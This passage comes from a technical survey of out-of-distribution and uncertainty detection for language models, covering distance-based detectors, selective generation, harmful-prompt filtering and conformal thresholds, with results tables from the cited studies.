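| 20 Newsgroups / CLINC150 | Topic and style | 100.0% | 96.4% | 100.0% | 95.3% |
| IMDB / SST-2 | Mainly style | 99.6% | 89.3% | 96.7% | 86.5% |
| News categories / other news categories | Topic | 55.0% | 87.7% | 81.6% | 92.5% |

IMDB contains full movie reviews, and SST-2 contains single sentences from reviews, but both are labeled positive or negative. A classifier can predict sentiment without retaining the difference in style, so fine-tuning weakens the detector. Fine-tuning helps a great deal when the inputs are the same kind of text on new topics.

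The paper's title calls pretrained models "near perfect" for detecting a new domain. The first row supports that, but it is an easy test because short commands look nothing like newsgroup posts. The last row is more relevant to an assistant that receives only short requests, and there the frozen encoder with the plain Mahalanobis distance was barely better than chance. Uppaal and colleagues did not test the relative distance, which helped a lot with the frozen BERT on CLINC150, so their results may understate how well a frozen encoder can detect new topics.

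When the unfamiliar texts came from a different domain, longer fine-tuning made detection worse. For 20 Newsgroups against RTE, a set of sentence pairs from news and Wikipedia, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance fell from 96.1% after one epoch to 94.5% after ten, while classification accuracy rose from 79.1% to 85.8%. After four epochs, accuracy was already 85.1% and the AUROC was still 95.8%. Uppaal and colleagues recommend early stopping as a good compromise.

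Training only a linear classifier on top of a frozen encoder gave much lower accuracy, about 61% after 100 epochs compared with 86% for full fine-tuning after ten. An assistant that has to notice both new intents and entirely unrelated text, such as a pasted news article, could reasonably run a frozen and a fine-tuned encoder side by side.

### Pooling the tokens and choosing the layers

A transformer splits a request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each token at every layer, so a 12-layer encoder produces 120 vectors for a ten-token request. Detectors usually use the last layer's CLS vector, which belongs to a marker placed before the text and is also the classifier's input.

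Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, average all the vectors instead:

z = (1/L) Σᵢ (1/n) Σⱼ hᵢⱼ

where hᵢⱼ is the vector for token j in layer i, n is the number of tokens and L is the number of layers. They used Mahalanobis distance with fine-tuned RoBERTa encoders and averaged the results over four familiar datasets, taking most of the unfamiliar texts from other tasks:

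| Vectors used | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| CLS, last layer | 96.74% | 17.42% |
| All tokens, last layer | 97.04% | 14.82% |
| CLS, all layers | 97.38% | 13.26% |
| All tokens, all layers | 99.25% | 3.12% |

These gains did not carry over to new topics. When Chen and colleagues separated the two kinds of change, the AUROCs were:

| Familiar / unfamiliar | What changes | CLS, last layer | All tokens, all layers |
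|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 / IMDB | Mainly style | 69.86% | 97.57% |
| SST-2 / customer reviews | Mainly style | 75.46% | 82.26% |
| Five news categories / the rest | Topic | 83.41% | 83.83% |
| CLINC150 / out-of-scope requests | Topic | 97.58% | 97.88% |

A further experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests why. They trained simple classifiers to predict properties of a sentence from its features. Averaging the features over all tokens and layers raised accuracy at predicting sentence length from 48.6% to 91.3%, and also raised accuracy at predicting grammatical properties. IMDB reviews are much longer than SST-2 sentences, so length alone could account for a large part of the improvement on that pair.

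For an intent classifier, this sensitivity can be a drawback. The assistant should probably answer a long, rambling question about a bank balance, so flagging it for its length would be a mistake. Averaging is more attractive when the builder wants to catch text from a different source. On CLINC150, the usual CLS vector does nearly as well as averaging.

The exact layer matters less than whether the features come from inside the encoder or from the classification head. RoBERTa's head has an extra layer before the logits, and Uppaal and colleagues got better results from that layer's input than its output. With newsgroup text as the familiar data and CLINC150 as the unfamiliar data, using the output raised the fine-tuned network's FPR95 from 18.9% to 25.5%.

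### When each intent has only a few examples

A company setting up a new assistant may have only five or ten sample requests per intent. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* shows that a covariance matrix estimated from so few examples can be poor even when the features are good. It fine-tunes RoBERTa on five examples per intent from ROSTD, another collection of requests with 12 intents. Estimating the covariance from those 60 examples gave an AUROC of 85.0%. Estimating it from all 30,000 training requests raised AUROC to 98.9% without further training of the encoder.

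A builder with only 60 examples can use shrinkage instead. With α fixed at 0.1, the benefit depended heavily on the number of intents. On a version of ROSTD with three broad intents, the detector had five examples per intent, or 15 in total, which can vary along at most 14 of the 768 feature directions. Shrinkage raised the AUROC from 71.4% to 94.9%. On CLINC150, five examples per intent gave the detector 750, and shrinkage raised the AUROC only from 94.3% to 94.8%. At ten per intent, shrinkage made no difference.

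Adding intents also makes detection harder, because an out-of-scope request is more likely to resemble one of the intents. On CLINC150, going from 3 to 20 intents reduced the distance from an out-of-scope request to the closest intent mean by 20%. A detector that worked well at launch therefore needs retesting when new intents are added.

### Larger language models

In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023), Liu, Zhan and colleagues repeated such tests with LLaMA, Meta's 2023 family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. These models read from left to right, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole request, and the detector uses that vector as its feature.

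This study took the banking or travel requests from CLINC150, treated half of the intents as familiar and held out the rest. The detector therefore had to tell a question about an account balance from one about bills. With the Mahalanobis distance, a fine-tuned RoBERTa had an AUROC of 82.1% on the banking version, far below the 98.4% that Podolskiy and colleagues measured on the dataset's own out-of-scope requests. Results reported on CLINC150 are therefore not always comparable.

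The frozen 7-billion-parameter LLaMA reached about 89% on banking requests and the 65-billion one about 95%. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned the smallest model to write the name of the intent. They compared the Mahalanobis distance with cosine distance to the closest familiar example, which is a nearest-neighbor score with k = 1:

| Examples per intent | Banking, Mahalanobis | Banking, cosine | Travel, Mahalanobis | Travel, cosine |
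|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 90.5% | 50.0% | 91.0% |
| 5 | 86.3% | 96.2% | 89.7% | 97.4% |
| 10 | 93.7% | 96.8% | 97.5% | 98.2% |
| All | 95.8% | 96.4% | 98.0% | 97.8% |

Cosine distance clearly outperforms Mahalanobis distance only when examples are scarce. With all the training data, the two are practically tied, though Liu and colleagues conclude that cosine distance is the better detector. With one example per intent, each example is its own class mean, so the covariance matrix is zero and Mahalanobis distance can't rank inputs. Shrinkage might close much of the gap at five examples per intent, but the study did not include it.

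They attribute the success of cosine distance to LLaMA's features pointing in more varied directions than RoBERTa's. The average cosine similarity between two CLINC150 requests was 0.47 for LLaMA and 0.999 for RoBERTa. I doubt this explains much, because a detector ranks inputs, and a ranking can be accurate even if all the similarities lie between 0.998 and 1. In the same study, cosine distance on a frozen RoBERTa reached 99.8% with 20 Newsgroups as the familiar data.

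On SST-2, distance detectors worked better when LLaMA was fine-tuned to write the class name than when it was fine-tuned with a separate classification layer. Storing the frozen model's weights as 8-bit integers lowered the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC from 99.1% to 95.5%, while storing them as 16-bit numbers hardly changed it.

Better language models seem to make better detectors, at least within this narrow range. With cosine distance and fine-tuning on all the banking examples, LLaMA scored 96.4% and its successor LLaMA 2 scored 97.0%, compared with 93.2% for OPT, an older model of similar size. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) also tests fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models, but uses likelihoods instead of distances. Models built for sentence embeddings had no consistent advantage in Chen and colleagues' tests. Without fine-tuning,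 the three they tried had average FPR95s of 11.5% to 28.6%, compared with 3.1% for an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa with all its tokens and layers averaged.

All of these encoders date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are a weak guide to current language and embedding models. Someone using a newer model can hold out a few known intents, preferably ones closely related to the rest, and compare how well the plain, relative and cosine distances flag them.

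## Flagging unfamiliar prompts sent to a language model that generates text

An intent classifier picks from a fixed list, but a model that summarizes, translates or answers questions can write anything, so a detector has no classes to measure distances from. Unfamiliar prompts can still lead to useless output. Ren, Luo and colleagues trained a summarizer on BBC news articles, and its entire summary of some CNN articles was "All images are copyrighted" (*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, 2022). A developer may want to detect unfamiliar prompts or to withhold poor outputs, and a score that works well for one purpose can work badly for the other.

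### Gaussians for prompts, outputs and general text

Ren and colleagues used transformers in which an encoder reads the input and a decoder writes the output one token at a time. Their procedure is:

1. Run the training inputs through the encoder and average each input's last-layer token vectors into one feature.
2. Fit a single Gaussian, with mean μ, to these features.
3. Do the same with the decoder's vectors for the training set's reference outputs, such as the published summaries.
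4. Fit a background Gaussian to features from broad general text. For the output version, use the outputs that the model itself generates from that text.
5. Score a new input or output by its relative Mahalanobis distance, using this background.

For classifiers, the background is a Gaussian fitted to all the training data. Here, that would be the same Gaussian as in step 2, so the difference would always be zero. The background therefore has to come from other text. For summarization, Ren and colleagues used C4, a large collection of web pages. The subtraction cancels directions in which news articles vary as much as web pages do, and keeps those in which news articles vary less.

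The obvious alternative is perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about its own output. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. If a model gives its two output tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen each token from four equally likely options.

With BBC articles as the familiar data, the AUROCs were:

| Unfamiliar texts | Perplexity | Input, plain | Input, relative | Output, plain | Output, relative |
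|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 42.4% | 65.1% | 82.8% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| Articles from 38 other publications | 66.5% | 79.9% | 93.0% | 93.3% | 96.2% |
| Reddit stories | 90.9% | 97.4% | 99.8% | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Casual dialogues | 85.1% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 99.8% |

Perplexity tended to be lower for the summarizer's CNN and Daily Mail summaries than for its BBC ones, so it did worse than chance at flagging unfamiliar prompts. Ren and colleagues suggest that output features work better here because bad summaries, such as repeated or irrelevant text, are very different from published ones.

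For English–French translation, input features worked better. The relative distance scored 95.9% on computing texts and 96.9% on subtitles, while perplexity scored 34.3% and 35.9%. On legal texts, however, the relative distance scored only 38.9%. These texts shared more of their vocabulary with the training data than any other test set did, and the model translated them very well, so accepting them did little harm.

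Ren and colleagues also trained a logistic regression to separate familiar features from background ones. It detected CNN and Daily Mail articles even better, at 99.7% with input features, but gave news articles and dialogues similar scores. The relative distance put the other news articles between the BBC articles and the dialogues, an ordering that is more useful for deciding how much to trust an output.

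### Deciding when to withhold an output

To measure quality, Ren and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate 100 summaries from each of four datasets on a scale of 1 to 5. For translations, they used BLEURT, an automatic quality measure. They computed Kendall's τ between each score and quality. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of outputs that the two rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Without ties, a τ of 0.256 means the score and quality give the same order for about 63% of pairs.

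Their simplest combined score adds two percentile ranks, one for perplexity and one for distance. An output at the 30th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for distance gets 120, so the system withholds it before one at the 70th and 20th, which gets 90. With the signs turned so that a positive τ means the score is useful, the results were:

| Score | Summaries, BBC only | Summaries, all four datasets | Translations, familiar only | Translations, all |
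|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Relative distance | 0.053 | 0.385 | 0.147 | 0.195 |
| Sum of ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 | 0.321 | 0.361 |
| Separate quality model | 0.337 | 0.381 | 0.184 | 0.336 |

The relative distance here uses output features for summaries and input features for translations. One of the separate quality models is a network that checks whether an article supports its summary. The other is COMET, which was trained on human ratings of translations.

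Adding the distance helped on the mixed data but hardly at all on familiar data. The system withheld summaries of Reddit stories and dialogues first, and kept nearly all the BBC, CNN and Daily Mail summaries until it had withheld about 30% of the total. Half of this test set came from Reddit and dialogues, though, so a news summarizer that rarely receives such texts would gain less.

### What averaging the tokens hides

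In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) object to averaging the token vectors, the first step of this procedure, because different sets of vectors can have the same average. In their toy example, each familiar text has two token vectors, one near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1). Each unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

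Their solution starts from a rewritten Mahalanobis distance. For an averaged feature z̄, the squared distance is

Σⱼ (wⱼᵀz̄ − wⱼᵀμ)²

where wⱼ is an eigenvector of the covariance divided by its standard deviation. AP-OOD learns the vectors w instead, and also uses them to decide how much each token counts. Token i with vector zᵢ gets the weight

aᵢ = exp(β wᵀzᵢ) / Σₖ exp(β wᵀzₖ)

and the pooled value is Σᵢ aᵢ wᵀzᵢ. The detector compares this with the value it gets by pooling all the training tokens in the same way. If β is zero, every token counts equally, and with enough vectors the method can reproduce the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

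In the toy example, let w = (1, 1) and β = 1. The two familiar tokens have projections of 2 and −2 and weights of about 0.98 and 0.02, so their pooled value is 1.93. Both unfamiliar tokens have a projection of 0, so their pooled value is 0. The pooled training value is also 1.93, so the squared difference from it is 0 for familiar texts and 3.7 for unfamiliar ones.

Training minimizes the average squared distance of familiar texts minus Σⱼ log‖wⱼ‖². Without the logarithm, setting every w to zero would be a perfect solution. The language model stays frozen, and the full method uses several vectors for each term in the sum. Hofmann and colleagues trained it for 1,000 steps on 100,000 familiar texts, with as many parameters as a covariance matrix has entries. The average FPR95s were:

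| Score | Summarization, input | Summarization, output | Translation, input | Translation, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 39.7% | 41.5% | 80.5% | 84.3% |
| Nearest neighbors | 60.6% | 39.0% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| Deep SVDD | 27.8% | 32.3% | 83.1% | 85.7% |
| Perplexity | – | 63.2% | – | 77.1% |
| AP-OOD | 4.7% | 16.3% | 75.3% | 70.4% |

Deep SVDD trains a small network to map familiar features close to a single point. AP-OOD's largest gain was on CNN and Daily Mail articles. Using input features, it wrongly accepted 12.9% of them as familiar, while the Mahalanobis distance accepted 92.2%. On translation, AP-OOD was the best method on average but still accepted most unfamiliar sentences.

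This table omits the relative distance because it needs background text. A builder who has such text can use Ren and colleagues' logistic regression, which scored 99.7% on CNN and Daily Mail articles, compared with 97.5% for AP-OOD without background text. But when Hofmann and colleagues gave several methods the same C4 examples, AP-OOD had the highest AUROC at every sample size.

Some baselines performed very differently in the two studies. With output features, the plain Mahalanobis distance scored 94.4% on CNN and Daily Mail articles for Ren and colleagues but only 62.7% for Hofmann and colleagues. This may be because Ren and colleagues fitted the Gaussian to published summaries, while Hofmann and colleagues appear to have used generated ones.

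Perplexity's AUROC changed even more, from 34.3% on computing texts for the earlier translation model to 91.3% for the later one. Hofmann and colleagues argue that perplexity suits translation because a sentence has few valid translations, so uncertainty about the wording more likely means the sentence is unfamiliar. But that should have helped the earlier model too. Ren and colleagues trained their model for 2 million steps, while Hofmann and colleagues trained theirs for 100,000. This difference may matter, but neither study tests it.

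### Token distances as a measure of doubt

*Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) tests whether distances can also identify wrong answers from general-purpose models. It evaluates Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion) on eleven datasets, using the prediction rejection ratio. This ratio measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as a system rejects those with the highest uncertainty scores. It is 0 for rejecting answers at random and 1 for rejecting them in the best possible order.

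Distances from averaged features were practically useless, with ratios near or below zero on most datasets. Computing a distance for every token and averaging the distances worked better, especially with features from the middle layers. Fitting the Gaussian only to tokens from good answers was also important, improving the ratio by 0.2 to 0.3 on two of the datasets.

The final method computes the relative distance at every layer, compresses the results to ten numbers and trains a linear regression to predict answer quality. Another version also gives the regression the probability of the whole answer. For Llama, the ratios were:

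| Dataset | Answer probability | Token distances | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 0.405 | 0.504 | 0.816 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.380 | 0.606 | 0.642 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.353 |
| TriviaQA (short factual answers) | 0.687 | 0.394 | 0.702 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 0.450 | 0.324 | 0.419 |

These results are useful, and the method adds only 5% to 8% to the computing time, while methods that generate several answers add at least 315%. But the score no longer measures unfamiliarity in the usual sense, because its reference set consists of good answers and the regression learns from examples of good and bad ones.

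Performance also depends on the subject matter. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained the regression on the other datasets and tested it on TruthfulQA, the ratio for the combined version fell from 0.353 to 0.122, well below the ratio for answer probability alone. A different way of combining the two scores did better, at 0.283.

### Modeling only acceptable prompts

A detector can also treat harmful prompts as unfamiliar inputs. Most safety filters learn from examples of harmful text, so they may miss new kinds of attack. In *Trust the Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) fit their detector, T3, only to acceptable prompts, using about 40,000 from three public collections of instructions and conversations.

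T3 computes each prompt's features with three separate sentence encoders, so it doesn't need access to the language model's internal features. It scales the features to unit length and draws a ball around each acceptable reference prompt, just large enough to contain that prompt's k nearest neighbors. It then records whether the new prompt falls inside any of these balls, and how many. It also draws a ball around the new prompt, sized by its neighbors among the other prompts under test, and records whether any reference prompts fall inside and what share do. This gives four numbers per encoder, or twelve in total. A Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around familiar data, turns the twelve numbers into a score.

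Ganguly and colleagues count harmful prompts as the positives. Their FPR95 is therefore the share of acceptable prompts that T3 wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the harmful ones. For the version with the support vector machine, the results include:

| Harmful texts | AUROC | False alarms, T3 | False alarms, best other safety tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 99.4% | 2.0% | 51.7% |
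| Davidson (hate speech) | 99.1% | 3.5% | 10.7% |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 96.8% | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 95.8% | 17.3% | 66.5% |
| JailbreakBench | 86.2% | 45.4% | 66.9% |
| BeaverTails | 60.8% | 87.6% | 72.7% |
| XSTest | 58.0% | 87.6% | 73.8% |

*Trust the Typical* claims that its method, T3, reduces false alarms on OffensEval 37-fold relative to DuoGuard, which had a false-alarm rate of 75.2%. The Perspective API, a commercial toxicity filter in the same comparison, had a rate of 51.7%, so the reduction relative to Perspective is about 26-fold. On Civil Comments, Perspective did better than T3.

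A larger problem is that the harmful and acceptable texts came from different sources. OffensEval consists of social media posts, while the acceptable texts are mostly instructions for an assistant. T3 may partly be recognizing posts rather than insults, in which case it would also flag a friendly post. The nearly constant results across more than 14 languages raise the same concern, because they don't show that T3 accepts harmless prompts in those languages. T3 did little better than chance on XSTest, which consists of short, plainly worded questions.

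One result counts against this explanation. An attack called HILL disguises harmful requests as a student's questions, and T3 still detected them with an AUROC of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 4.4%. However, the disguised requests may share a recognizable style. T3 and every other method did no better than chance on pairs of preferred and rejected assistant replies, where both replies often contained similar toxic language. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that the method depends on a carefully chosen set of acceptable prompts.

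Two of T3's four measurements also depend on the other prompts in the test. If the test contains a hundred similar insults, each has close neighbors, so the ball around it is small and contains few acceptable prompts. A single insult among ordinary prompts would get a larger ball and might score lower. Anyone deploying T3 should test it with a realistic mix of prompts.

### Carrying the scores over to false statements in reasoning

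Each step of text generation is a classification, with the vocabulary as the list of classes. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) therefore use two detectors for classifiers, NCI and fDBD, to detect wrong answers in reasoning tasks. Both compare the feature z at each step with the weight vectors that turn it into logits. A low average score over all steps suggests that the answer is wrong.

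NCI measures how closely z points toward the weight vector of the most likely token. fDBD measures how far z would have to move before another token became the most likely. For the top token a and an alternative b, in a model without bias terms, the latter comes to

|(w_a − w_b)ᵀz| / (‖w_a − w_b‖ · ‖z‖)

and fDBD averages this over the alternatives. Suppose w_a = (3, 0), w_b = (0, 4) and z = (2, 1). The logits are 6 and 4, z is 2/5 = 0.4 from the boundary, and dividing by its length gives 0.18. Doubling z would raise the softmax probability of a from 88% to 98%, but the fDBD score would still be 0.18.

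The original detectors measure z relative to the average training feature, which is impractical to compute for a large language model. Liu and colleagues replace this average with the point where the logits differ least, which is zero for Llama 3.2. NCI then reduces to the largest logit divided by the length of z. Neither score now measures distance from the training data, so their success is weak evidence about whether unfamiliarity causes errors.

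They do identify wrong answers moderately well. For Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, the AUROCs for separating wrong answers from correct ones were:

| Score | CSQA (common sense) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | AQuA (algebra) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 63.2% | 69.6% | 72.9% |
| SelfCheckGPT, three sampled answers | 64.2% | 74.3% | 66.0% |
| NCI | 66.1% | 76.3% | 74.4% |
| fDBD, most likely alternatives only | 69.2% | 76.4% | 76.2% |

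SelfCheckGPT looks for contradictions between several answers to the same question. This is harder in reasoning tasks, where correct solutions can reach the answer in different ways. The two new scores need only one answer and add about 2% to the generation time. They also outperform perplexity on TruthfulQA (68% versus 64%). Liu and colleagues caution that the advantage can shrink on datasets such as TriviaQA, where answers are only a few tokens long.

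### From an unfamiliar prompt to a wrong answer

A model can answer familiar prompts wrongly and unfamiliar ones correctly, even when a detector's results seem to suggest otherwise. In Ren and colleagues' summaries, the distance had a fairly strong relation to quality across all four datasets but almost none within the BBC articles. Differences between the datasets can produce this pattern on their own.

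Suppose a summarizer receives 100 news articles and 100 dialogues, and summarizes 80 of the articles well but only 20 of the dialogues. A detector gives every dialogue the same high score and every article the same low one. Across all pairs of one bad and one good summary, the bad one has the higher score in 64%, the lower score in 4%, and the same score in 32%. With ties counted as half, the AUROC for detecting bad summaries is 80%, although the score doesn't separate good summaries from bad ones within either group.

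Familiar prompts can also get false answers because the training text is wrong. For example, many people believe that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, so a model may have seen the question many times, often with the wrong answer. TruthfulQA collects questions of this kind. A model can also make an ordinary mistake partway through a school mathematics problem, even when the problem is in a standard format.

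A language model can respond well to an unfamiliar prompt. The output distance easily distinguished CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC ones, but the combined score dropped the CNN and Daily Mail summaries late, and the order in which it dropped the datasets matched their average quality. Refusing all the CNN and Daily Mail articles would have discarded many usable summaries. Similarly, a model that has learned to add can correctly add two long numbers it has never seen together.

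It is unclear what counts as "familiar" to a general-purpose model. Its training data is vast and often secret, and Vazhentsev and colleagues point out that the model may perform badly even on some of that data. Liu and colleagues warn that a small sample of such varied text could easily be biased. Hofmann and colleagues add that training in several phases makes the training distribution ambiguous. For example, a prompt may resemble billions of web pages from the first phase but none of the conversations used later to turn the model into an assistant.

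As with pretrained image networks, what counts as unfamiliar depends on the reference set the builder chooses. If a company uses its own customer-service questions as the reference set, the detector may flag "What is the capital of France?" even though the model would almost certainly answer correctly. Such flags are useful for keeping an assistant on topic. To recognize wrong answers to on-topic questions, the company would need to test a score on correct and incorrect answers from its own domain.

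## Setting the threshold and deciding when to abstain

A builder can set a detector's threshold using only familiar data. Whether the flags are useful also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are and which inputs the classifier gets wrong.

### A threshold from held-out data

1. Set aside n familiar inputs that played no part in training the network, fitting the detector or choosing its settings.
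2. Score them and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α, which is the share of familiar inputs that the detector may flag.
4. Multiply n + 1 by α, round down, and use the score in that position as the threshold. Flag any new input that scores higher.

With 999 held-out inputs and α = 5%, the threshold is the 50th-highest score.

The data used for the fit score too low to set the threshold. The covariance matrix is fitted to those same inputs, which shortens their distances, and each stored feature is its own nearest neighbor. Leaving each input out of the fit in turn would fix both problems, but the network would still have been trained on that input. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, note that neural collapse, the tight gathering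 of features around their class means, often occurs on the training set but not on the test set. New familiar inputs therefore tend to lie farther from the class means than training inputs do.

### Conformal p-values

The same rule can be written as a p-value, which Bates, Candès and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for outliers with conformal p-values*, study in detail. For a new input x with score s(x), it is

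p(x) = (1 + number of held-out scores ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1)

If 12 of 999 held-out scores are at least as high as the new one, its p-value is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.013. Flagging inputs with p ≤ 0.05 is the same as flagging those that score above the 50th-highest held-out score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) applies these p-values to many of the usual detectors, including the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor distances.

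For a familiar input, the guarantee is

P(p(x) ≤ t) ≤ t for every t between 0 and 1

The guarantee holds because the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when ranked among the n held-out scores, so it lands in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. The features don't have to be Gaussian, and the score doesn't have to be good at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The only assumption is that the held-out inputs and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but video frames often aren't, because frames from one drive resemble each other more than frames from different drives. Even ten thousand held-out frames from ten drives may therefore provide little information about an eleventh drive.

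The guarantee doesn't cover how many unfamiliar inputs the detector catches. A detector that scored inputs at random would satisfy it while flagging 5% of familiar inputs and 5% of unfamiliar ones. A result of p = 0.013 doesn't mean that the input has a 1.3% chance of being familiar, since that chance also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are.

The 5% is also an average over all the held-out sets that the builder might have drawn. For one particular set, the true false-alarm rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is the threshold's position in the sorted list. For α = 5%, this gives:

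| Held-out inputs | Position of threshold | Middle 95% of true false-alarm rates |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 5th | 1.7% to 10.0% |
| 999 | 50th | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 9,999 | 500th | 4.6% to 5.4% |

Novello and colleagues checked this law on about 530,000 extra SVHN images. They used 53 separate groups of 10,000 as held-out sets and measured the false-alarm rate of each on the remaining images. The spread of these rates almost exactly matched the prediction.

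A builder who wants more certainty can set a stricter threshold. With 999 held-out inputs, using the 39th-highest score instead of the 50th keeps the true false-alarm rate at or below 5% for about 95% of held-out sets. Novello and colleagues use a stronger correction, developed by Bates and colleagues, that covers all thresholds at once. Requiring 99% confidence that the false-alarm rates were not underestimated usually lowered AUROC by one to two points. For the nearest-neighbor distance on CIFAR-10 with near inputs, AUROC fell from 90.7% to 89.7%. This drop is large for such benchmarks, where the best method often leads by only a fraction of a point.

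### How many flags are right

Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are unfamiliar. Its threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs and flags 80% of unfamiliar ones. The system then flags 80 unfamiliar inputs and 495 familiar ones (5% of 9,900). Only 80 of the 575 flagged inputs, or 13.9%, are unfamiliar.

The same detector and threshold give very different results when the share of unfamiliar inputs changes:

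| Unfamiliar inputs in 10,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 80 | 495 | 13.9% |
| 500 | 400 | 475 | 45.7% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 450 | 64.0% |
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 250 | 94.1% |

AUROC and FPR95 are the same in every row because neither depends on the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar inputs. A detector that looks precise on a benchmark with equal numbers of each can therefore overwhelm its operators with false alarms in ordinary use.

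Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a higher threshold accepts 99.5% of familiar inputs but catches only half of the 100 unfamiliar ones. It raises about 100 flags, and half of them are correct. The lower threshold catches 30 more unfamiliar inputs but raises about 445 more false alarms, or about 15 for each extra catch. It is the better choice only if missing an unfamiliar input is worse than making 15 needless checks.

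When inputs arrive in batches, the builder can directly control the share of flags that are wrong. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m inputs from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most qk/m, and flags the first k inputs. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* proves that this procedure keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong flags, at or below q even though conformal p-values depend on one another. This guarantee is again an average over held-out sets.

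With m = 10,000 and q = 10%, flagging 80 inputs requires the 80th-smallest p-value to be at most 0.0008. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so this takes at least 1,249 held-out inputs. With exactly 1,249, all 80 flagged inputs must score higher than every held-out input. If a detector catches 80 unfamiliar inputs only at a 5% false-alarm rate, it would flag far fewer under this rule, possibly none. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2026) is an example of continuing research on such batch tests.

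### The risk-coverage curve

Most users care more about whether the answer is wrong than about whether the input is unfamiliar. A risk-coverage curve plots risk, the share of answers that are wrong, against coverage, the share of inputs answered. To draw it, the evaluator sorts the test inputs by score and lets the system answer the lowest-scoring ones first. If a system answers 4,000 of 5,000 inputs and gets 200 of them wrong, its coverage is 80% and its risk is 5%.

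The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages the risk over all coverages, so lower is better. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) recommend it as the main measure for comparing scores, but add that some uses may require looking at one part of the curve. For example, an operator who can send 20% of inputs to a person needs to know the risk at 80% coverage.

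In a typical example, *MARVEL* (2026) reports that risk on one medical image dataset stays near zero up to about 50% coverage with most kinds of unfamiliar image, but only up to about 30% with corrupted images and held-out classes. The coverage at which risk starts to rise depends partly on how many unfamiliar images the evaluator includes, since no detector can answer them all correctly. The classifier's accuracy also affects the curve. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) points out that an ensemble may have a lower curve than a single network just because it makes fewer errors, even if both are equally good at recognizing their errors.

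*Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) defines coverage as the share of all inputs that are accepted, while some later work defines it as the share of familiar inputs that are accepted.

### When most errors fall on familiar inputs

Suppose the classifier in the base-rate example is right on 90% of familiar inputs. It then misclassifies 990 of the 9,900 familiar inputs and all 100 unfamiliar ones, because those belong to new classes. The second row below assumes that it is also right on 90% of the familiar inputs flagged by mistake. The last row describes a hypothetical confidence score that also flags 575 inputs, including 250 familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong but only 40 unfamiliar ones.

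| Rule for abstaining | Inputs answered | Wrong answers | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstain | 10,000 | 1,090 | 10.9% |
| Detector that catches 80% of unfamiliar inputs | 9,425 | about 960 | 10.2% |
| Perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs | 9,900 | 990 | 10.0% |
| Confidence score | 9,425 | 800 | 8.5% |

The perfect detector has an AUROC of 100% but removes less than a tenth of the errors. If it orders the familiar inputs at random, abstaining on more of them leaves the risk at 10%. The confidence score catches half as many unfamiliar inputs as the imperfect detector but leaves fewer wrong answers. With 5,000 unfamiliar inputs instead of 100, the perfect detector would cut the risk from 55% to 10%.

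An unfamiliarity detector can also reject correct answers. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes inputs that differ from the training data but that the model still classifies correctly. Rejecting these inputs only makes the system less available. This can't happen with inputs from new classes, because the classifier has no correct answer for them.

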